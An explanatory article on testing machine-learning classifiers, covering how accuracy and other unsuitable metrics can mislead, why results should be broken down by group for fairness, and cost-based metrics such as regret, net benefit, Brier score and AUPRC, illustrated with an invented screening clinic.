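# Missing fairness checks and unsuitable metrics in machine-learning model testing

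## How a model is tested and what the two mistakes are

A classifier is a program that learns from past examples how to sort cases into categories. Banks use classifiers to predict which borrowers will default, and hospitals use them to identify patients who may have a disease. Before releasing a classifier, its developers run it on cases it has not seen, compare its output with the true answers, and summarize the comparison as a number. They decide whether to release the classifier or keep working on it largely based on that number.

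Two mistakes are common when testing a model. One is choosing a metric that does not reflect what the model is for. The other is not checking whether the model fails some groups of people more often than others. Neither mistake produces an error message, and the test report can still look excellent.

### From training to release

A model is trained on labelled examples, each of which pairs what the developers know about a case, such as a patient's age and blood values, with the outcome they want to predict. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its output fits the labels. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes the usual result as a risk score with a threshold. The model gives each case a number and treats the case as positive if the number is above the threshold.

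A good fit to the training examples is very weak evidence that a model will work on new ones, because a sufficiently complex model can memorise the training examples, as Lones points out in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021). Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples as a test set, which Lones advises using only once, at the end, on one finished model. Teams usually build many versions of a model, adjusting each one based on how the last one scored, and they need a separate validation set for those rounds. If they use the test set every round, they end up fitting the model to it, and the final score is too high. Information from the test set can also leak into training in less obvious ways, such as when a team rescales its variables using averages from the whole data set before splitting off the test examples.

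The test set must also resemble the data the model will be used on after release. Lones gives the example of outdoor photographs all taken on one sunny day. If the training and test sets both come from these photographs, the test cannot show whether the model fails in the rain.

Training a model and choosing its threshold are separate jobs. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, compares them to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. The library's default threshold is a probability of 0.5, which its maintainers concede is a poor choice for most uses. Doctors looking for tumours would flag patients at a much lower probability, because missing a cancer does far more harm than running another test. In an insurance example from the same manual, the best threshold was around 0.02.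 Developers should tune the threshold on data not used for training. They then score the model on the test set and release it if the result satisfies them.

### The confusion matrix and the basic metrics

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease, and 500 of them are ill. The base rate (the share of a population that is truly positive) is therefore 5%. Model X, an invented classifier, flags 600 people, of whom 300 are ill. Each person is either ill or not, and either flagged or not, which makes four groups. Statisticians call the table of these four counts a confusion matrix.

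| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X flags | 300 true positives (TP) | 300 false positives (FP) | 600 |
| X does not flag | 200 false negatives (FN) | 9,200 true negatives (TN) | 9,400 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Most of the common metrics are ratios of these counts. The last column below gives the score for calling everyone healthy, which requires no model.

| Metric | Formula | Model X | "Everyone is healthy" |
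|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 60.0% | 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 50.0% | undefined |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 3.2% | 0% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 54.5% | 0% |

Recall divides the 300 ill people X correctly flags by all 500 ill people, while precision divides the same 300 by all 600 people X flags. X therefore misses 200 ill people and sends a worrying letter to 300 healthy ones. Lowering the threshold flags more people, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower value, so a model needs both to be high to get a high F1. The false positive rate is only 3.2%, but there are 9,500 healthy people, so X wrongly flags as many people as it correctly finds.

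All of these metrics depend on where the threshold sits. AUROC does not. To compute it, developers plot recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the resulting curve. The curve's full name, receiver operating characteristic, is a relic of wartime radar, according to Google's online course on machine learning. The area has a simple meaning:

AUROC = P(a random positive case scores higher than a random negative case)

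Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not measure performance at the one threshold the clinic uses. Model X could have the same four counts with any AUROC from about 0.58 to 0.99, depending on how its scores rank people on each side of the threshold.

Doctors who want to read the score as a probability need calibration, which is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A score R is calibrated for an outcome Y if, for every value r,

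P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r

If a model is calibrated, one in five people with a score of 0.2 should be ill. Barocas and colleagues caution that this describes everyone with that score as a group, not any one person, and that it may not hold within subgroups. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 5% of the people in the clinic are ill, a model that gives everyone there a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish ill people from healthy ones.

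### The mistake of an unsuitable metric

X has an accuracy of 95.0%, the same as a rule that calls everyone healthy. This is the accuracy paradox. Compared with that rule, X gains one correct answer for each ill person it flags and loses one for each healthy person it flags. It flags 300 of each, so the gain is zero. A clinic that went by accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer X to no screening, although X finds 300 ill people and the rule finds none.

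Accuracy behaves this way because it counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. The default threshold of 0.5 rests on the same assumption, since Barocas and colleagues show that it is the best cut-off when the two errors are equally bad. The rarer the positives, the higher the accuracy of a useless model that never predicts one. Google notes that such a model scores 99% at a base rate of 1%. Accuracy remains the usual default, Google explains, because it uses all four counts and gives a fair rough picture when the data has similar numbers of positives and negatives.

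The same pattern appears in real data. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 45,211 records from a bank's marketing campaign. Its accuracy averaged 0.903 and its AUROC 0.916. But its Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predictions and truth on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.446, and the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.586. Liu and colleagues conclude that the large number of true negatives made the model look better than it was. That seems right about accuracy but a little harsh on the model's ability to rank cases. The 0.916 and 0.586 are not directly comparable, because a random ranking scores 0.5 on AUROC but only the base rate (the share of positive cases) on the precision-recall area.

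An unsuitable metric can also lead someone to choose the wrong model. On a data set of car evaluations, the same researchers found a single decision tree slightly more accurate than a random forest, at 0.917 against 0.904. But the tree's log loss, a penalty that grows steeply when a model assigns high probability to a wrong answer, was 3.00, against 0.34 for the forest. The tree is therefore slightly better for someone who needs only the label, but much worse for someone who acts on the probabilities.

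The mistake is to rely on a metric that can be high even when the model does badly at what its users need it to do. Accuracy is the most common example, but other metrics can be misleading too. For instance, the clinic would get a recall of 100% by flagging all 10,000 people.

### The mistake of a missing fairness check

Now split Model X's results between two groups of patients.

| Group | People | Ill | Ill people found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
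|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 400 | 270 | 240 | 95.4% | 67.5% | 52.9% |
| B | 2,000 | 100 | 30 | 60 | 93.5% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Both | 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 300 | 95.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |

X misses about a third of the ill people in group A and 70% of those in group B. Both groups have a base rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 3.2%, so X's performance differs only in the share of ill people it misses. The overall results hide this difference because the overall recall of 60% is a weighted average, and four-fifths of the ill people are in group A.

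A team that never draws up this table has made the mistake of leaving out the fairness check. This check is called disaggregated evaluation, and it means reporting a metric for each group of people as well as overall. A team can choose its metric well and still leave the check out. An older page of Google's course illustrates this with a made-up tumour model and 1,000 patients. Overall precision is 80% and overall recall is 72.7%, and both are sensible metrics. But the model finds 10 of the 11 women with tumours and only 6 of the 11 men. With so few ill patients, a gap that wide would turn up about 15% of the time even if the model worked equally well for both sexes. The gap between groups A and B is based on 500 ill people and is far too large to be explained by chance.

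Alsayed (2026), in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness*, reports a system with an overall accuracy of 75.5% that missed between 14% and 31% of actual positives depending on race, and between 11% and 50% depending on age. The paper gives no group sizes, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

Leaving group membership out of the model's inputs, as some developers do to avoid the issue, rarely works. Barocas and colleagues explain that many features, each only weakly related to a person's sex, can together predict it with high accuracy. A model can therefore treat women and men differently without being given their sex.

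A gap in recall does not prove discrimination. The disease may be harder to detect in group B, or the training data may have contained few patients from that group. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that under European Union law, a statistical disparity does not necessarily amount to discrimination, though it can shift the burden of proof to the organisation defending the practice. Without the table, a team cannot investigate why group B fares worse.

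### How the wrong metric hides a gap between groups

Suppose that the clinic does compare the groups, but on accuracy. It gets 95.4% against 93.5%, a difference of less than two points, and most people would call that a pass. The recall gap in the same data is 37.5 points. The reason is that, for a group with base rate b,

accuracy = b × recall + (1 − b) × (1 − false positive rate)

At a base rate of 5%, recall has a weight of one twentieth in accuracy. The false positive rates are equal, so the 37.5-point difference in recall produces an accuracy gap of 0.05 × 37.5, or about 1.9 points. The gap would be smaller for a rarer disease.

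The accuracy gap between the groups can also disappear. If X raised 22 false alarms in group B instead of 60, its accuracy would be 95.4% in both groups, but it would still miss 70 of the 100 ill people in group B. The rule that calls everyone healthy has no gap at all, with an accuracy of exactly 95.0% in each group.

Grazioso and colleagues found a similar contrast in census records. They trained a random forest to sort people into three classes by income and education, and its accuracy differed between women and men by 0.037. The equalized-odds gap, which compares how the model classifies women and men who truly belong to the same class, was 0.334, nine times as large. The two figures differ partly because accuracy averages over everybody, while the equalized-odds gap tracks the class with the widest gap, which is usually what a fairness check is meant to find.

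The fairness guidance for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software library, warns that strong overall metrics can obscure poor results for some groups and that a good result on one metric may not carry over to another. It is harder to say how often the two mistakes occur together in practice. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda based on a literature review, treats the absence of any fairness test as the most basic problem in validation. It also names metrics that do not fit the application as a possible source of unfairness, but reports finding no studies of that problem in the field.

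People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about how to test a model. Some defend a single overall score because it lets anyone compare models by the same measure. Others want to choose the metric based on how much harm a missed case and a false alarm each do. Advocates of disaggregated evaluation want every test to report results separately for each group. Still others doubt that a team can learn much from good scores on stored data, even scores broken down in detail, because the model may be predicting the wrong quantity for everyone. They want developers to check the prediction target (the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict) and to monitor what happens once the model is in use. Many researchers hold more than one of these views.

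## The case for one overall score

A team may try dozens of versions of a model before it releases one. For each new version, someone has to decide whether it is better than the previous one. People who favour a single score want that decision to be quick and want anyone who checks it to reach the same answer.

### Choosing between versions of a model

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for engineering teams, Andrew Ng (2018) advises teams to choose one number and sort all their models by it. His example has two classifiers that look for cats in photographs. Classifier A has a precision of 95% and a recall of 90%, while classifier B has 98% and 85%. Neither is better on both measures, so the team cannot choose between them from those two numbers alone. A's F1 score is 92.4% and B's is 91.0%, so the team can choose A.

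Ng expects much of a system's progress to come from dozens of gains of about 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice by playing with the app. He thinks a validation set of 10,000 examples gives a good chance of detecting one. That is optimistic, because a gain of 0.1 points is ten extra correct answers, which can be distinguished from chance only if the two versions give different answers on no more than about 25 examples. Still, scoring each version takes far less time than trying it out by hand.

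Ng lets teams set limits on some criteria instead of combining them all into one formula. In another example, he compares three models by accuracy and running time, sets a limit of 100 milliseconds, and picks the most accurate model that meets it. He calls running time a satisficing metric, meaning that it only has to be good enough, and accuracy the optimizing metric. For a device that wakes up when its owner says a certain word, he would minimise how often it misses the word while allowing at most one false alarm every 24 hours.

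In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, Martin Zinkevich gives similar advice about the number that a training algorithm optimizes. He recommends that teams track many metrics but train on a simple one, such as whether a user clicked on a link. User happiness matters more, but it is very hard to measure, and team members often disagree about the true goal. Zinkevich adds that early in a project most metrics rise together whichever one the team optimizes, so a long debate over the choice gains little. He expects that later on, improving one metric will start to make others worse.

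### Leaderboards and shared tasks

A common score also lets people who have never met compare their work. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho credits much of machine learning's success to the common task framework, a term coined by the linguist Mark Liberman. Competitors receive the same training data and submit models, which a referee scores automatically on a test set that no competitor has seen. A public table of the scores is called a leaderboard.

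Donoho traces the idea to machine translation. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research and concluded that glamorous theories were distracting people from poor translations. The research nearly stopped for decades. By the late 1980s a team at IBM was making progress using Canadian government documents in English and French, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began running shared tasks with a neutral referee. From then on, a theory had to produce better scores. According to Liberman, error rates in such contests fall by a fixed percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements, until they level off.

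In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) attributes the recent speed of AI progress to shared data, shared code and public challenges. He argues that other techniques would have improved in much the same way as neural networks with the same investment. This is hard to test because computing power also grew enormously over the same years.

Fixing the score in advance also stops developers from choosing a favourable one afterwards. Suppose a new model is as good as an old one, and its developers compare the two on five unrelated metrics. The chance that the new model comes out ahead on at least one is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Real metrics overlap, so the chance is lower in practice, but a developer who chooses the metric after seeing the results still has a good chance of finding a favourable one.

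Even naming a single metric leaves researchers some room to change their scores. Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), reviewed 107 papers on evaluation problems. One problem was that researchers could shift BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, by up to 1.8 points by changing settings that papers often don't report. On one data set, the top two systems were 0.14 points apart. A referee therefore has to specify the scoring code as well as the metric.

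### Whether rankings hold up on new data

When many researchers tune their models to the same test set for years, the top-scoring models may simply be those that best fit its quirks. Two 2019 studies looked for this effect in the models of the time.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade. They drew on the original image sources and repeated the labelling procedure as closely as they could. They then ran existing models on 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the models' rankings barely changed. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third. AlexNet, the neural network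 that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

On ImageNet the old and new scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

A five-point lead on the old test set became about five and a half points on the new one. If later models had merely fitted the old test images more closely, their leads should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues attribute the lower scores to slightly harder images, because they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their new candidates.

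Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), studied 120 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores during the contest, but their private scores, revealed only at the end, decide the winner. If contestants were fitting their models to the public part, the models should do worse on the private part.

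Of the 34 contests scored on accuracy, only one showed a large mismatch between public and private scores across all submissions, and its data had not been split randomly. Among the best submissions, any overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy, even though the busiest contest received 35,247 submissions. Most of the other contests with notable gaps between the two scores had very small test sets, including one with 90 public examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. Lones's rule of using a test set only once looks stricter than necessary for a set that large.

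More recent papers treat rankings as more reliable than the scores themselves. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) cites Moritz Hardt's argument that model rankings often carry over to other data sets and tasks, but adds that they are stable only when the models learned from the same data. *PhysicsBench* (2026), which presents a leaderboard for engineering models, warns that rankings depend on which tasks the organisers include and how they combine the scores. The best method can also change with the amount of training data, so the leaderboard ranks methods separately for each task and data size. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likens benchmarks to psychological and educational tests, whose scores support wider conclusions only under conditions that researchers must state.

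A leaderboard is therefore good evidence of which model is better on similar data by the same metric, but much weaker evidence of how accurate a model will be after release. The ranking also may not hold for a small group within the data, because Recht, Roelofs and their colleagues compared only overall scores.

### Leaving out protected attributes

Some people see no need to look at groups separately. Their argument, known as fairness through unawareness, is that a model cannot discriminate on a protected attribute it never sees. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. HackerNoon's *Why Algorithmic Fairness Is Elusive*, based on an interview with Sharad Goel of Stanford, describes this approach as putting certain group labels off limits, for example when an algorithm predicts who qualifies for a loan or who will reoffend.

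If a model does not use race as an input, two applicants with otherwise identical records get the same score, whatever their race. An outsider can verify this by reading the list of inputs, and the company does not have to collect sensitive information about its customers. But the model's error rates can still differ between groups.

One reason is that other features, called proxies, can reveal the group, as Barocas and colleagues noted. A person's neighbourhood, for example, may be a proxy for race. Even weak proxies can identify a group when combined. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group have a certain feature. A guess based on that feature alone is right 60% of the time. With 25 such features, all independent within each group, a guess based on whether the person has most of them is right about 85% of the time. With 101 features, it is right about 98% of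 the time. A training algorithm uses any feature that helps predict the labels, so if past outcomes differed between groups, it will tend to use features that reveal the group.

A stricter version of the view would remove proxies too. Goel calls the approach anti-classification in the abstract of a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, and he lists proxies alongside race and gender. But a team can reliably find proxies only by comparing its features with people's group membership, so it would have to collect the data that unawareness was supposed to make unnecessary. It would also have to discard many useful features that are at least weakly related to age, sex or race.

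Unawareness, or withholding group membership from a model, can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose students in group B get less coaching for an entrance exam, so that a student from group B who scores 70 does as well at college as a student from group A who scores 75. A model without group data has to make the same prediction for everyone who scores 70, which will be too low for group B. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) shows with an empirical example from college admissions that including variables such as race can make decisions fairer and more efficient.

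### Building the best predictor first

Kleinberg and colleagues also offer a better argument for keeping fairness out of the choice of model. They write, "A preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator", where the estimator is the method that produces the predictions. They argue that people should instead account for fairness when they use the predictions, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups.

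A simple version of the argument goes as follows. Let p(x, g) be the expected college performance of an applicant with record x from group g. A college admits applicants whose expected performance is at least c, but it wants a fairer intake and gives group B a bonus of w. Its rule is then:

- admit an applicant from group A if p(x, A) ≥ c
- admit an applicant from group B if p(x, B) ≥ c − w

The bonus lowers the threshold for group B but does not appear in p. A college therefore wants the most accurate predictions it can get, however much it cares about fairness. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020) for a planner who builds the algorithm herself. Her concern for fairness does not affect how she trains it, even if the data are biased, as long as they contain some useful information.

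This is a good reason not to make a model less accurate for the sake of fairness, but the college still needs group data. It has to know each applicant's group to apply the rule (leaving aside legal objections in the United States to such comparisons). To choose w sensibly, it also has to know how each possible threshold would affect each group.

The argument also assumes that p is accurate for both groups. A real model only approximates p, and the version with the best overall score may approximate it well for a large group and badly for a small one. Model X, for example, misses most of the ill people in group B. Lowering the threshold for group B would find more of them, but it would not give the model the information it lacks. If X ranks the unflagged patients in group B no better than chance, matching group A's recall would mean flagging nearly 1,000 more healthy people out of the 1,900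 in group B. The clinic would discover the problem only by testing group B separately.

### Equal scores with different failures

Very different models can share the same overall score. At the clinic, a model that is 95% accurate for both groups would tie with one that is 97% accurate for group A and 87% accurate for group B.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-back data but behave differently elsewhere. To look for this, they trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. Accuracy on the standard test was about 75.9% every time, with a spread of roughly 0.1 points. Yet on average, two of the models gave different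 answers on 16% of the test images. On heavily pixelated images, the spread in accuracy was about 20 times as large.

They then trained ten models to recognise skin conditions, again changing only the random starting values, and compared the results by skin type. Accuracy varied more between models within some skin types than it did overall. Accuracy on small groups varies more by chance, so they shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance alone would produce. For one skin type, with 798 images, chance produced as much variation only 3% of the time. For the other three types they tested, it did so at least 29% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory. That is fair, because at least one of four independent tests would give a result that unusual by chance about 11% of the time.

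In a larger experiment on gender, they trained the language model BERT five times from scratch, then adapted each copy 20 times for tasks such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy on the pronoun task stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the models differed significantly in how much they relied on associations between gender and occupation. The random seed determined the extent of that reliance, which a developer would probably want to decide deliberately.

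A team that relies on the overall score alone can miss gaps between groups. If several models have the same score, the team can choose the one with the smallest gap without losing anything on its main metric.

### Ranking candidates and approving a release

Those who recommend a single number do not let it alone decide whether to release a model. In Zinkevich's example, an engineer improves a model that predicts which apps people will install. Installations rise in a live experiment, but daily users fall by 5%, so the team does not launch it. Ng imagines a cat classifier that is more accurate than its rival but occasionally lets through a pornographic image. He considers its performance unacceptable and recommends changing the metric. Google advises teams to agree on one metric for comparing models and to set separate goals that a model must meet to be acceptable.

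A model that wins a contest may still never be used. Donoho describes a winning model as essentially ready for deployment, but concedes in a footnote that Netflix never implemented the winner of its million-dollar contest to predict customers' film choices.

A release decision has to account for rare failures, but an average gives them little weight. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that a system with 99% accuracy can have severe faults in the remaining 1%. An average can also hide poor performance for one group. In one example, Ng tracks a classifier's accuracy in four markets and suggests averaging the four figures. But accuracies of 95%, 95%, 95% and 75% average to 90%, the same as four accuracies of 90%. The average is useful for comparing versions during development, but someone deciding whether to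 launch in the fourth market needs that market's figure.

A single score can therefore rank candidates, but it isn't enough to decide whether to release one. The clinic could make both decisions using Ng's satisficing limits. It could require a recall of at least 60% in each group, then choose the model with the highest F1 among those that pass. Model X would fail because its recall in group B is 30%, however well it did overall. A computer can check the limits as fast as it calculates F1, so the team would still get a quick answer on each new version. The clinic would still have to decide which metric to limit and where to set the limit, and statisticians disagree about which comparisons between groups measure fairness well.

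## The case for choosing metrics by the cost of errors

Suppose the clinic again offers screening to 10,000 people and has a second invented model, Y, which flags 1,600 people, including 450 of the 500 who are ill. Y misses 50 ill people, compared with 200 for X, but using it means the clinic sends worrying letters to 1,150 healthy people instead of 300. The clinic would keep X if it chose by accuracy (95.0% for X and 88.0% for Y) or by F1 (54.5% for X and 42.9% for Y).

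Whether X is the right choice depends on how much worse it is to miss an ill person than to alarm a healthy one. Say the clinic's doctors think a miss does as much harm as nine false alarms. If each false alarm costs one unit, the totals are:

- cost of X = 300 + 9 × 200 = 2,100
- cost of Y = 1,150 + 9 × 50 = 1,600

Y does about a quarter less harm, so accuracy and F1 both rank the worse model higher. People who choose metrics by the cost of errors think a metric suits a task only if it ranks models by how much harm their errors cause.

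### Costs, regret and the best threshold

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) bases this view on a cost model from a 1922 paper about weather warnings. Acting on a warning costs C whether or not the storm comes, and failing to prepare for a real storm costs L. At the clinic, C is the cost of following up a flagged person and L is the cost of missing an ill one. C has to be smaller than L, since otherwise the clinic should never flag anyone.

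Only the ratio c = C/L affects which model is better, so Flores and colleagues set L to 1. They then subtract what a perfect model would cost, which is c for each ill person and nothing for each healthy one. This leaves the cost of the errors alone:

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | c |
| Ill | 1 − c | 0 |

The average of these costs over everyone tested is called regret:

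regret = c × (false positives / people tested) + (1 − c) × (false negatives / people tested)

A miss counts (1 − c)/c times as much as a false alarm, so the doctors' figure of nine means c = 0.1. Regret is then 0.021 for X and 0.016 for Y, the same ratio as the totals of 2,100 and 1,600.

The cost ratio also determines the best threshold. Take a person whose chance of being ill is p. Flagging them is a mistake if they are healthy, so its expected regret is c(1 − p). Not flagging them has an expected regret of (1 − c)p. The clinic should flag them if

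c(1 − p) ≤ (1 − c)p, which simplifies to p ≥ c

With a calibrated model, the clinic should therefore flag everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. The rule can lead to wrong decisions if the model is badly calibrated. For example, a model that reported half the true risk would score a person with a 15% risk at 7.5%, and the clinic would wrongly leave them out.

Medical researchers usually express the same comparison as net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by their relative cost. At a threshold t,

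net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of people tested. At a threshold of 0.1 the weight on a false positive is one ninth. If X and Y both flag people at that threshold, their net benefits are 0.0267 and 0.0322. Switching from X to Y is worth as much as finding between five and six more ill people per 1,000 tested, with no extra false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero and flagging everybody has one of −0.056, so both models are better than either of these policies.

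Misses do not appear in the formula for net benefit, but they lower it because each miss means one fewer true positive. Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit equals the base rate minus regret/(1 − c), so at any one threshold the two measures rank models the same way.

### What common metrics assume about costs

Setting c to one half in the formula for regret gives accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − 2 × regret

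The formula for accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight, though few patients would consider them equally bad in prostate cancer screening. Flores and colleagues give this example, in which a miss can lead to death and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ill people and the share of healthy people classified correctly, is a popular replacement when one class is rare. Y scores 88.9% on it and X scores 78.4%, which is the right order for this clinic, but partly by luck. With 500 ill people and 9,500 healthy ones, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as 19 false alarms do. This ratio depends entirely on how common the disease is, which is a poor guide to how harmful a miss is. If the same disease became more common, balanced accuracy would give each miss less weight relative to a false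 alarm.

AUROC does not depend on one threshold, so it cannot correspond to one cost ratio. Flores and colleagues use a result by the statistician David Hand, who showed in 2009 that for a calibrated model with base rate π,

AUROC = 1 − (average regret) / (2π(1 − π))

The average here covers many cost ratios, and the model's scores determine how much weight each ratio gets. If many patients score near 0.3, for example, cost ratios near 0.3 get heavy weight. Two models tested on the same patients can therefore have their regret averaged with different weights. Hand objected that the harm of missing a cancer should not depend on which model a hospital is testing.

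The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. It equals twice the average regret over all cost ratios from 0 to 1, with every ratio counting equally. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two when they state this result, but include it in their proof.) Log loss is also an average of regret, but with much more weight on ratios near 0 and 1:

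log loss = ∫ regret(c) / (c(1 − c)) dc, for c from 0 to 1

Log loss may therefore suit decisions in which one error is far worse than the other. Both measures are proper scoring rules, which means that no predictions have a better expected score than the true probabilities.

Flores and colleagues match metrics to decisions by asking whether each case can be decided on its own or whether there is room for only a fixed number, K, as with beds in an intensive care unit. They also ask whether the developers know the threshold when they choose the model.

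| | Each case decided on its own | Room for only K cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known | Net benefit, or accuracy if both errors cost the same | Precision or recall among the K highest scores |
| Threshold uncertain | Brier score or log loss | AUROC or area under the precision-recall curve |

They think most real decisions belong in the lower left cell, which is debatable because many services have limited capacity. If the clinic could follow up only 600 people, it could not act on all of Y's flags, and it would need to know how many of the 600 people with Y's highest scores were ill.

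### Which metrics researchers report

Published evaluations rarely follow this scheme. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to analyse 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Accuracy appeared in more than half of the papers on binary classifiers at ICML and FAccT, while AUROC was the most common metric at CHIL. Fewer than 15% of papers reported a proper scoring rule. The language model probably misread some papers, but only a very large number of errors would change the overall pattern.

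It would be unfair to call all of these papers mistaken. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between testing a learning method and testing a model for a particular use. A researcher who compares two training methods on a standard collection of photographs often has no error costs to consider. Hutchinson and colleagues worry about what happens when developers of real applications copy the researchers' habits.

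Hutchinson and colleagues studied 200 papers from vision and language conferences held between 2017 and 2021. Most of the common metrics in those papers did not distinguish between the two kinds of error. The papers rarely reported results by group, and none was found to include a fairness analysis.

Contest organisers have more reason to justify their metric, since it decides who wins. For *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) read 42 papers describing classification tasks at SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests. In 73.8% of them, the organisers gave no argument for their metric or said something like "as is standard". Only 10.9% gave an argument that Opitz considered sensible.

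The choice of metric can change which system wins. In a 2017 SemEval task, 37 systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. The organisers ranked them by macro recall, the average of the recalls for the three classes, and two systems tied for first place at 68.1%. The fifth-placed system scored 66.9% but had the highest accuracy of the top eight. Its recall also varied much less across the three classes, from 64.0% to 69.8%, while one winner's ranged from 51.4% to 87.8%. Someone who needed a system that worked reasonably well on every kind of tweet might have preferred the fifth-placed one. Opitz thinks the organisers chose their metric with care, and suggests that contests with several defensible metrics could name several winners.

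Even a named metric can be ambiguous. Researchers use "macro F1" for two different formulas, whose results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opitz found that fewer than a quarter of the SemEval papers printed a formula. One team in a 2023 contest reported training its system without knowing which version the organisers used.

### The dispute over rare outcomes

Researchers also disagree about whether AUROC is suitable when positives are rare. Critics point out that the false positive rate can be low even when most of the flagged people are healthy. Suppose the disease were ten times rarer and X kept its recall of 60% and its false positive rate of 3.2%. X would flag 30 ill people and about 314 healthy ones. Its precision would be about 9%, but its AUROC would stay the same.

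Many researchers therefore recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it (AUPRC). Liu and colleagues call the curve "often more informative" for skewed data. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compares methods for predicting missing connections in networks. It reports that AUROC and AUPRC rank the methods quite differently when true connections are rare, and recommends AUPRC.

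McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is the wrong reason to choose between them. They write both areas in terms of the false positive rate, FPR. If t is the score of a randomly chosen positive case and π is the base rate, then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases scoring above t]

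The difference that depends on the model is that AUPRC divides by the share of cases scoring above the threshold t. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so false positives there lower AUPRC the most.

For example, suppose a model ranks ten cases, with the only two positives in second and tenth place. Moving either positive up one place corrects one wrongly ordered pair and raises AUROC from 0.44 to 0.50. Average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, starts at 0.35. It rises to 0.60 if the positive in second place moves to first, but only to 0.36 if the positive in tenth place moves to ninth.

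The better behaviour depends on where on the list mistakes do harm. A drug company that can afford to test only the most promising molecules cares about the top of the list, and McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for such a task. They recommend AUROC for early cancer screening, where the worst mistakes are low scores for people who have cancer. Cancer is rare in both a small clinic and a national programme, but neither can use that rarity to decide which mistakes to fix first.

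McDermott and colleagues also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can favour some groups over others. Positive cases from a group with a high base rate tend to rank near the top, where corrections raise AUPRC the most. They prove an extreme version for two groups. If the model is calibrated for one group and that group's base rate approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC the most will almost certainly involve two people from the other group.

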